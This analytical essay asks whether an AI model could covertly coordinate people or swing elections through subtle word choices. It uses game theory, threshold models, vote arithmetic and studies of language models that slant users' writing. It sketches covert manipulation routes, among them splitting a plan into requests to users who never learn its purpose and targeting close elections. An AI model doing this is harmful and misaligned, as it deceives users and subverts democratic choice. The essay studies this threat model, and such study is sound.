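A public announcement can help people work something out even when it tells each of them only what they already know. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was the muddy one. Since he said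 no, she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. They could not have done this without the announcement. Halpern and Moses point out that if the father had instead taken each child aside without the other noticing, the information would have been "of no help at all". An assistant that talks to each resident separately is in much the same position as that father.

### The electronic mail game

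The generals' demand for complete certainty is unrealistic. The economist Ariel Rubinstein replaced it with probabilities in the electronic mail game, and still got a discouraging result. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with the generals. The enemy may be prepared, in which case any attack fails. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and sends a message if it isn't. Every message that arrives prompts a confirmation, and any message can get lost. Each general gets 1 from a successful attack, −M from a failed one, and 0 from staying in camp.

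Take a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, a 1% chance that any message goes astray, and M = 10.

- A second general who hears nothing can explain the silence in two ways. Either the enemy is prepared (10%) or the first message went astray (90% × 1% = 0.9%). The first explanation is about 92% likely, so the second general stays put.
- A first general who sent a message and got no reply can also explain the silence in two ways. Either the message went astray (1%) or the reply did (99% × 1% = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, and it would mean that the second general is staying put. Attacking is worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 10 ≈ −4.5, so the first general stays put too.
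- A second general who received one message, but no answer to the reply, goes through the same reasoning about the first general. So does each general at every later stage.

The generals therefore never attack, however many messages arrive. If they obeyed an order to attack after one message, they would attack together 99% of the time when the enemy was unprepared. They don't attack because each general tries to guess what the other will do. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

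Few people would behave like this. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that it can be reasonable to attack after a few messages. The proof that rational generals never attack assumes that they have a common belief in each other's rationality, and Lederman shows that without this assumption they can attack.

In experiments, many people do take the equivalent risk. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 people play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. They may meet in the canteen only if both arrive before nine, and otherwise should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that the other will arrive at 9:00, so the office is safer. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't rule out that the other will arrive at 8:50 and choose the office for that reason, so the office is safer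 for them too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. Players kept trying to meet in the canteen, although the penalty for a mismatch could be hundreds of times larger than for a successful meeting.

So lexical steering can't create common knowledge in the strict sense, but that alone doesn't rule out its coordinating people. Morris and Shin explain that for approximate coordination it is enough if everyone thinks the fact highly probable, thinks it highly probable that everyone else does, and so on. With the payoffs above, a general should attack if at least 91% sure that the other will. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant that looks even more favourable to an AI assistant. A mediator gives both players the same information, and they can coordinate if its messages fail rarely enough.

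### Why an unnoticed signal fails

The generals and the canteen players all knew what they were trying to coordinate, and the generals recognized a message when they got one. A resident who reads "shut" without noticing the choice of word hasn't learnt that there is a plan. Not everyone knows of the plan, then, so the first step in the definition of common knowledge fails, and so does every later step. Replacing knowledge with high probability doesn't help, because she isn't 91% sure, or even 1% sure, that others will join a sit-in she has never thought of.

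Even if each resident noticed the word, that wouldn't be enough for the residents to act together. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that people must also be able to see that others have seen the same thing. Neighbours who each watch a vandal through a gap in the curtains don't know that the others are watching too. In one experiment, participants read stories about two people who knew of the same event. When the two had witnessed it together, 63% of participants thought it justified to credit them with beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. When one had found out without the other's knowledge, 23% mistakenly thought the same.

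Such mistakes could help a steerer a little, since people sometimes act on knowledge they wrongly think others share. But they can only make this mistake about something they have noticed. If the forty residents were as unobservant as the players in the picture game, about one of them would notice that the assistant kept writing "shut", and she would have no reason to think that anyone else had.

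The conversations could lead to a joint act even though they are private and take place at different times. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a definition under which people can acquire common knowledge at different moments. Under this definition, a message sent by carrier pigeon can take seven or eight hours, provided that the pigeon always arrives. An assistant could come close to this by telling each of the forty residents about the sit-in and that it was telling the other thirty-nine, but that would be open persuasion.

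### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without any message. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with that person. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. People choose them because they expect others to find them obvious too.

A steerer might be able to make one place come to mind more readily than another, but this does little to make people's choices match. If two people each pick one of ten meeting places at random, they pick the same one 10% of the time. If the assistant's wording raises each person's chance of picking the library from 10% to 15%, and the other nine places remain equally likely, they match 0.15² + 9 × (0.85/9)² ≈ 10.3% of the time. To get them to match half the time, the steerer would have to raise each person's chance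 of picking the library to 70%.

Grand Central Station does much better because people trying to meet someone think about what the other person will choose. A small advantage can then grow because each person expects the other to choose the slightly more obvious place. Residents who don't know there is anything to coordinate have no reason to think this way.

A steerer could more easily use an existing focal point, such as the library on the evening of the council's vote. Opponents of the closure might well expect each other to come, but they would expect this because of the vote, whether or not the assistant wrote "shut".

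### A few early movers

Some people don't need to predict what others will do because they can wait and see. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. In the main example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

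More generally, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are at most x. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises past about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100.

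Near such a tipping point, a very weak influence could have a large effect. With a standard deviation of 12, the formula gives about four rioters if the average threshold is 25, but nearly 100 if it is 24.5. A change of wording that lowered people's thresholds by half a point on average would cause that increase. The crowd wouldn't need common knowledge of any plan, since everyone can see who has already joined.

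Most crowds aren't so close to a tipping point. If the average threshold is 30, lowering it by half a point leaves almost nobody rioting. Someone trying to steer a crowd would therefore have to know its thresholds quite precisely, and chance makes that difficult. Granovetter considers random crowds of 100 from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of these crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody has the threshold needed to follow. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same population.

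Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that this unpredictability depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds of 100 near the tipping point. When everyone followed their threshold, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. When people deviated at random about 3% of the time on average, all the crowds did, because eventually someone acted before their threshold was met and brought the number of participants up to the next person's threshold. This happened even faster in crowds of 1,000, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

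A steerer with a large audience may therefore not need to know exactly who is in the crowd. But if random deviations are enough to set off a crowd, it will probably riot without the steerer's help, and at a time the steerer didn't choose. The model also assumes that people can see each other and are already deciding whether to join one particular act. In the library example, this fits a petition that displays its signature count much better than a sit-in, because for a sit-in the steerer would first have to get people into the building.

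### Private recommendations

An assistant's conversations are private, so the most relevant idea from game theory may be the correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) explains the idea. A mediator picks a combination of acts at random and tells each player only their own part. This is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. The players can coordinate without hearing what the mediator told anyone else.

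Aumann illustrates this with a standard game called "chicken". Suppose two groups want the library's only meeting room at the same hour. Each can give way or insist. Each cell shows what the outcome is worth to the first group, then what it is worth to the second.

| | Second group gives way | Second group insists |
|---|---|---|
| First group gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First group insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

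The mediator never tells both groups to insist, and picks each of the other three combinations a third of the time.

- A group told to insist can be sure that the other was told to give way. It gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by giving way.
- A group told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have received either recommendation. It gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and would get (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by insisting.

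Both groups therefore obey. Each gets 5 on average, and they never clash. Without the mediator, the only equilibrium that treats the groups alike has them choosing at random, which gives them about 4.7 each and sometimes ends in a clash.

To see whether faint wording could serve as the recommendation, suppose that "shut" means "insist" and "close" means "give way". Each group reads its recommendation correctly with probability a, and their errors are independent. A group that reads "insist" should obey only if the other group is at least two-thirds likely to give way. That probability is now

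(1 − a(1 − a)) / (2 − a).

If a is 52%, the figure for the faintest image patterns, the other group gives way only about 51% of the time. Insisting is then worth about 3.5 and giving way about 4.0, so a sensible group ignores the recommendation. Following it makes sense only once a reaches about 77%.

A risky joint act requires more accurate reading. Suppose the mediator tells two residents either to both go to the library or to both stay at home, equally often, and they face the generals' payoffs. Each should go only when 91% sure that the other will, so each must read the word correctly about 95% of the time. Even the 63% from the synonym test after the picture game is well below that.

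These calculations also favor the steerer by assuming that readers know the code and the mediator's probabilities. A group has reason to follow a recommendation to insist because it can infer from it what the other group will do. A word that readers don't recognize as a recommendation might still change their mood, but they can't infer anything from it about anybody else.

### Contributing without knowing it

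People who don't know they are taking part in a joint act can't be deterred by the fear of acting alone, so they need no common knowledge, like the generals who simply obey orders. De Freitas and colleagues mention coral, which releases its eggs and sperm in time with the full moon although it has no beliefs about other coral. A steerer might divide a plan into innocent-looking parts, so that one person leaves a door unlocked, another brings a ladder and a third parks a van outside.

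All the parts still have to happen, and at the right time. If a plan has twenty parts and each has a 90% chance, all twenty happen only 12% of the time. A steerer could improve the odds by giving each part to many people. Suppose any of 168 people could do a given part, and each has a 1% chance of doing it on the right day. The chance that every part gets done is then about 2%. Doubling each person's chance to 2% raises the plan's chance to about 50%. The same doubling was useless with twenty chosen people, but it makes this plan feasible because the people are interchangeable.

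In theory, this gives weak influence more power over a specific joint result than any other route. An increase of one percentage point isn't absurd, since the government nudges in DellaVigna and Linos's collection averaged 1.4 points. But those nudges could name the act they were meant to encourage. The steerer would need twenty wordings, each making one particular act more likely on one particular day. Even the wording "be a voter" had no detectable effect in the larger experiments.

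The example also assumes that the parts are things people quite often do anyway. A town doesn't have 168 people who each have a 1% chance of leaving the library's side door unlocked on Tuesday. It may well have 168 people who might borrow a book that day, but such ordinary acts rarely combine into anything more specific than a total. On average, 67 people would act to fill the twenty parts, and the extra people could cause trouble, for example if a second van blocked the first.

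Open requests would work far better. An assistant could ask one user to leave a door unlocked for a delivery and another to bring a ladder by seven, without telling either about the other. Such a plan could be dangerous, and the users might never learn its purpose.

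## Small shifts added over a large population

Suppose ten million people are about to vote, and each is equally likely to choose either of two parties. If an AI system's vocabulary raises everyone's chance of choosing party A from 50% to 50.1%, party A can expect 10,000 extra votes. Nobody could detect this shift in a single voter, and an experiment would need about four million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of finding it. The "be a voter" experiments, with a few thousand people each, therefore can't rule out effects of this size.

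If n people vote independently, each as if by tossing a fair coin, A's total has a standard deviation of √n/2, or about 1,580 votes here. The shift is more than six times as large, so it takes A from an even chance of winning to near certainty.

Large populations help because the total shift grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with √n. The table shows the effect of the same 0.1 pp shift in electorates of different sizes.

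| Voters | Extra votes for A | Chance variation | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 158 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,581 | over 99.9999% |

The bandwidth objection has little force here. Suppose the steerer has one set of words that moves everyone 0.1 pp towards A and another that moves everyone 0.1 pp towards B. A single vote then carries about three millionths of a bit about which set the steerer used, but the winner reveals almost a whole bit. The steerer does not need any particular vote to carry much information, because the count adds up the small effects of the same choice on ten million votes.

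### Why noise cancels and bias does not

A reader's response to a word is the average effect c plus a personal departure uᵢ, so the average response of n readers is

c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

If the departures are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the second term has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With ten million readers, that is about σ/3,160. The first term stays at c however many readers there are. The steerer can therefore do without knowing how each reader will respond, which was the main difficulty in the precision objection. When "shut" divided the town 60–40, a fifth of the effect remained, which may be sufficient if the population is large enough.

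The steerer still needs c to have the right sign. Averaging preserves the steerer's mistakes as well as its successes, so if a word backfires by 0.1 pp, party A loses 10,000 votes. If Maier and colleagues are right about nudges, even professionals often get the direction wrong.

The cancelling also depends on the departures being independent, which they aren't when something affects many people at once. Election polls are a well-measured example. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races with the results in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the pollsters' stated margins imply. The part of this error shared by all polls of a given race averaged about 2 points. Pollsters tend to have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and to make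 similar guesses about who will vote, so averaging more of their polls doesn't remove the shared error. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) gives the example of the 2016 American election, when public polls understated one candidate's support in several swing states.

A very large sample can create false confidence. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a survey run through Facebook that overestimated state vaccination rates by 16 percentage points in March 2021. Its confidence intervals were tiny because so many people had answered.

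The shared part of the error both helps and hinders a steerer. If an assistant gives everybody the same slant, the effect survives averaging, as the bias in a polling method does. But the effects of scandals and recessions also survive averaging, and the steerer doesn't control them.

### Assistants that tilt what people write

There is good evidence that AI systems give many people's texts the same slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families improve social media posts or draft new ones from a written argument. They instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and atheism.

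To measure slant, the researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers that put about 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side. They compared the scores before and after the rewriting, using equal numbers of posts for and against each topic where they could. With this balance, the changes would tend to cancel if a model merely made everyone sound more emphatic. Instead, the model gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar slants, though for a few combinations of model and topic the slant was too small to distinguish from chance.

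Someone who controls a model can also change the direction of its slant. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a sentence such as "You strongly support conservative views" to the model's instructions, the slant shifted to match. They also traced a slant in Grok's explanations of posts on X to one line of its instructions.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted a little, in many directions. When any of three language models revised the same essays, the meaning shifted further and mostly in one direction, even when the instructions asked only for grammar corrections. The students' revisions therefore behaved more like independent noise, and the models' more like a shared bias.

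Not every shared distortion moves an average, though. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, with and without help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the opinions of writers who had used it as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Asking the models to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. But if supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme, the average opinion in a balanced population stays the same.

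These studies show that a slant can reach many people's writing without anyone planning it. They are much weaker evidence about lexical steering, because the models often changed what the texts claimed. In experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, 61% of the posts against feminism supported it after gemma-3-12b-it had improved them, while only 0.4% of the posts in favour turned against it. With gpt-5.6-luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. One model turned a post that mocked climate change as a hoax into a call for climate action. The researchers still found a slant after leaving such reversals out of their main analysis, but a post can gain new claims without changing its stance.

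A further experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that rewriting has less influence when it stays close to the original. They showed 7,996 people some of the paragraphs and measured how far each moved the reader's opinion. The AI versions that had most changed readers' impressions of the text and its writer moved opinions by 2.9 points more than the originals did, while those that had changed impressions the least had no detectable advantage.

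### How a network could amplify a slant

People also influence each other, so a slant in what they write could feed back into what they think and then into what they write next. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a standard model of opinion change, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, to which they add an AI system that rewrites everybody's posts. Opinions again run from 0 to 1. At each step, every person's opinion becomes

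λ × (the opinion they started with) + (1 − λ) × (the average opinion in the posts they see).

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people keep giving to their original view. The AI turns a post that expresses opinion x into one that expresses

m × x + (1 − m) × ν,

where ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. If the population starts with an average opinion of x̄, a single round of rewriting changes the average post by (1 − m)(ν − x̄). Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They prove that if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the population's average opinion eventually moves by the one-off bias times

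(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Take λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8. The factor is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. Suppose that the average opinion starts at 0.50 and the AI pulls towards 0.60:

1. The AI raises the average post from 0.50 to 0.52, so the one-off bias is 0.02.
2. People read these posts, and their average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514.
3. They now write posts that average 0.514. The AI raises these to about 0.531, and the average opinion becomes 0.522.
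4. The process continues until people's attachment to their original views balances the pull. The average settles at about 0.532, a shift of 0.032, which is 1.6 times the one-off bias.

A stubborn population can dampen the slant instead of amplifying it. With λ = 0.6, the amplification factor is about 0.6. The average can never move past ν, however long the process runs.

A steerer that only swapped near-synonyms would presumably have an m very close to 1. With m = 0.99 and the other numbers as in the example, the one-off bias is 0.001. The network would multiply this by a factor of about 2.3, so the slant would still be tiny.

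Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations, using a map of who followed whom among about 81,000 Twitter users and a rewriting rule estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's edits. In the simulations on abortion, 60% of users had all their posts rewritten, and the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias in the most favourable of many settings. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require λ to be about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give other people's posts at least about nine times as much weight as their own original view.

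The researchers measured how the models changed the posts and used connections from a real network. They assumed everything else in the simulation, including the users' opinions and stubbornness, how often users turn to the AI, and that users take a rewritten post as its author's true opinion. Other researchers have tested the basic Friedkin-Johnsen model on people with some success, but no one has yet observed an AI system's slant spreading through a real network in this way.

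### A message to 61 million people

The best real example of a tiny effect adding up is an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided all adult American users who visited the site that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their page encouraging them to vote, with a link to find their polling place, a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

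The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. Bond and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 more people voted because they had seen the message themselves, and another 280,000 because a close friend had seen it. The second figure is less certain, since the effect per friend (0.22 points) was only slightly larger than chance could have produced.

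In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found an effect of 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They estimated that it produced about 90,000 extra voters directly and 180,000 through close friends. In both elections the indirect effect seems to have been larger than the direct one, which makes it more plausible that a social network could also amplify a steerer's influence.

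These numbers could easily matter. As Bond and colleagues point out, George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. That was less than 0.01% of the votes cast, so a shift of 0.1 pp towards Al Gore would have been several times larger than needed to reverse the result.

But the Facebook message openly urged people to vote, told them it was election day and helped them find their polling place. Even so, the version without friends' faces had an estimated effect on turnout of 0.00 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly half a point either way. A small effect remains possible, but if a plain reminder to vote does so little, it is hard to expect much from a change of synonyms.

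The experiment also raised turnout without changing how people voted. If the 340,000 extra voters in 2010 had split 52 to 48 between the parties, the party with the larger share would have gained a net 13,600 votes nationwide. To decide an election, a steerer would have to change people's choices or raise turnout mainly among people who already agree with it.

### Choices that institutions have already organized

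Ten million people vote on the same day without a steerer's help because an election, like the council's vote on the library, has a set date, places and list of options. Voters also don't have to fear acting alone, because a vote counts just as much if the neighbours stay at home. A rule then combines millions of separate votes into a single decision that binds everyone.

This is the best move available to someone defending the worry. A steerer that can't create a joint act can look for places where an institution has already done the coordinating and only a choice remains open. There are many of them besides general elections:

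- A referendum, a union ballot or a shareholders' vote turns a small majority into a decision.
- A market combines the orders of buyers and sellers into a price. Traders who have never heard of one another can push a share down together by each being slightly more inclined to sell.
- A deadline collects in one place what people would otherwise do at scattered times. If a petition needs 10,000 signatures by Friday to force a debate, the last few signatures are worth far more than the ones before.

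In such cases the outcome can be quite specific. A steerer might bring about "Party A takes control of the council on 6 May" without any voter learning that there was a plan. The bandwidth objection no longer applies, because the ballot paper already specifies the act. The two objections therefore don't rule out what some people fear, which is that AI could influence elections through faint, widespread slants.

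The steerer can still choose only among the options on the ballot. A contest between two parties gives it at most one bit of control over the future, however many people vote.

### Rivals, landslides and chosen people

The 1,580 votes of chance variation in the opening example come from treating voters as independent coin tosses. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that assumption against American and European election results and rejected it. If ten million people voted by coin toss, almost every election would end within 0.05 percentage points of a tie. Real voters respond to the same news, economy and candidates, so large electorates produce close results much less often than the coin-toss model predicts.

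As a first step towards realism, Gelman and colleagues mention a model in which each party's underlying support is itself uncertain, for example with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%. They consider even this too simple, but it greatly changes the steerer's prospects. A shift of 0.1 pp now changes the winner only if the result would otherwise have fallen within a narrow strip just short of 50%. The probability of that is about

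0.1 / (5 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8%. In the coin-toss model it was about 50%, since A would otherwise have lost half the time. A larger electorate doesn't help either. Once the uncertainty that voters share outweighs their individual noise, the chance of tipping the result is about the same with ten million voters as with a hundred thousand.

If one party leads by 52% to 48%, the steerer has to change 200,000 votes out of ten million, a shift of 2 percentage points. That is twenty times the shift in the example and more than the average effect of the government nudges that DellaVigna and Linos collected. The steerer also cannot easily target only the close races, because the polls it would use to find them share errors of about 2 points.

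The steerer could instead slant its words in every race and wait for some results to change. A slant of 0.1 percentage points towards the same party, with a 0.8% chance of changing each result, would change about five results in 608 elections, the number of elections in Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' data. Changing five governorships or Senate seats would be serious, even though the steerer couldn't choose which five.

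A subtle shift in vocabulary would also compete with other messages. According to Jones and colleagues, spending on American election campaigns rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to $7 billion in 2012, and reminders to vote generally have less effect in presidential elections because people hear so many. All these influences add up, so rival messages don't automatically cancel a shift of 0.1 percentage points. But campaigners who see their side losing support can respond with open arguments, which seem to have much more effect than synonyms do. Competing AI systems might also cancel out each other's slants, though this is less likely because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar slants in models from different developers.

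All of this assumes that word choice alone can move votes by 0.1 percentage points in a predictable direction, which no one has shown. The assumption is plausible, since wording experiments have found much larger effects on survey answers. But a 5- or 10-point effect on survey answers may shrink to nothing by the time people vote.

Even if the assumption holds, the reply works only for the first two of the four targets, moving an average attitude and raising the rate of an act. The 10,000 extra votes come from people scattered among ten million. The steerer can't predict who they will be, and can't identify them afterwards because nobody can tell which voters would otherwise have voted differently. If a word changes the decision of one person in a thousand, there is a 96% chance that it changes no decisions among the forty residents whom the steerer wants in the library. The chance that it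 changes the votes of both undecided councillors is one in a million.

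## Fitting the words to each reader

When a steerer sends everyone the same word, opposite reactions can cancel much of its effect, and it can't choose whom to influence. An assistant that has talked with a resident for years might be able to predict how she will react to a word. It could write "shut" to her and "close" to her neighbour, target the two undecided councillors, or prepare different people for different parts of a plan.

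Radio engineers use a similar remedy. The path between two antennas, called the channel, keeps changing, and a transmitter with information about its current state can adapt the signal. For a steerer, the state of the channel corresponds to the kind of reader it is writing to.

### What sorting can recover

Take the town where "shut" moves 60% of residents by an amount d in the intended direction and the other 40% by d the other way. The steerer guesses which group each resident belongs to, and is right with probability q in both groups. It writes "shut" to those it places in the majority and "close" to the rest. If "close" has no effect on anyone, the average shift is

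0.6 × q × d − 0.4 × (1 − q) × d = (q − 0.4)d.

If "close" instead has the opposite effect to "shut" on each group, every correct guess adds d and every wrong one subtracts d, so the average shift is (2q − 1)d. The last column of the table is based on this second case.

| Accuracy of sorting | Average shift, "close" has no effect | Average shift, "close" has the opposite effect | Chance of moving both councillors the right way |
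|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting, "shut" for everyone | 0.2d | 0.2d | 36% |
| 60% | 0.2d | 0.2d | 36% |
| 80% | 0.4d | 0.6d | 64% |
| 100% | 0.6d | 1.0d | 100% |

Sorting with 60% accuracy gains nothing here, because the steerer would be right just as often if it assumed that everyone belonged to the majority. In a town split 90–10, its guesses would have to be more than 90% accurate to improve on that assumption. Sorting helps most when the town is evenly split, because a single word for everyone then has no average effect. If the two words have opposite effects, sorting with 60% accuracy recovers a fifth of d.

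Steering a chosen group requires much higher accuracy. With 80% accuracy for each resident, the steerer has about a 0.01% chance of moving all forty the right way, and needs over 98% accuracy for an even chance.

The example also assumes that each resident always reacts to "shut" in the same way, but reactions may vary from one day to the next. People's choices matched the faintest image patterns 52% of the time. If 52% of people always followed the patterns and the other 48% always went against them, knowing which group each person belonged to would raise the capacity from about 0.001 bits to a full bit. If each person instead followed them 52% of the time, for reasons that changed from moment to moment, knowing who the person was would add nothing. Both cases produce the same average, but personalization can only help with differences that the steerer can learn about before it writes.

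### Personal data and arguments

Most experiments on personalization let the persuader tailor its arguments, so they are only indirect evidence about tailored wording. In the largest, the experiments on political conversation with about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons given for it, to the model's instructions.
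- They trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine further facts, such as age, education and party.
- They trained a second model on the same kind of data to pick the most persuasive of 12 or 20 candidate replies.

On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

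Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seem to have found a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants debated a political or social question for ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew six facts about a participant, such as their age and political affiliation, the odds that the participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked this information.

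That comparison changes both the persuader and the data. Compared with GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 49% higher, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%, which includes both no benefit and a large one. The original paper called this difference significant, but Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error.

The choice of baseline has misled other researchers too. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy. All the participants in the first three had received personalized answers. When a fourth included people who had not, the difference was not significant.

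### Knowing the person and knowing the response

Political campaigns have long tried to tailor messages to small groups of voters, a practice called microtargeting. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four American policy issues. Messages tailored to the reader's actual attributes moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points, messages tailored to false attributes by 3.1, and untailored messages by 6.2. The difference between tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, but the study found no sign that tailoring helped. Messages based on nine attributes did no better than those based on one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reports no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one.

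An earlier study by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues had a more encouraging result for campaigners. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, ads matched to one attribute of the viewer, such as party, were up to 70% more effective than the best single ad. Matching ads to more attributes added nothing, and the benefit varied a lot between the two policies they tested.

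The two studies gave the persuader different kinds of knowledge. Tappin and colleagues had first shown the ads to more than 23,000 people and trained a model on which people responded to which ads. GPT-4 received only a list of a person's attributes and had to guess what would appeal to them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged the groups' opinions or reduced them to stereotypes.

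*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of messages meant to make people choose more efficient light bulbs, also found that measured responses helped. It estimates that the best single message would bring the average energy intensity of people's choices to 1.88, while choosing a message for each person based on twenty facts would lower it to 1.84. With ten facts, the advantage over the single message shrank to 0.01. More detail did help here, but the total gain was only about 2%.

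There may also have been little to gain from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages tend to sway different groups in similar ways. But *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* points to a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected subgroups differently.

If people respond to arguments more uniformly than to connotations, experiments with arguments understate how much sorting could improve lexical steering. In the 60–40 town, perfect sorting multiplied the average shift by three or five, but the shift could not exceed d, the effect of the right word on the right person. For near-synonyms, d is probably small.

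### The same arguments in different words

Yazan and colleagues came closest to testing tailored wording by itself. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city's flood-barrier project and the budget experts recommended for its risks. An assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for half the participants it explained them with terms and analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies.

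When the assistant's tone was neutral, this tailoring made it less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the untailored version. Praise and emojis made up for most of the loss, but the warm, tailored assistant still did no better than the plain one. The version hardly affected people's decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

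A covert steerer would tailor its words less clumsily than this assistant, which openly told people that it was drawing on their background and used analogies that made its answers about 21 words longer. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the loss from tailoring was no longer significant, but there was still no sign of a gain. Yazan and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people relied less on models that wrote in the sociolect (language variety) of those people's own social group. In another experiment, fitting explanations to people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement in two of three tasks, but that changes the content as well as the wording.

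In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had ChatGPT write two versions of real political ads, one for people who enjoy new experiences and one for people who prefer the familiar. Participants rated an ad as slightly more persuasive when it suited their personality. The effect was less than half as large as the effect among the original Facebook ads, which differed in subject as well as style. With the older model GPT-3, the effect of rephrasing was indistinguishable from chance.

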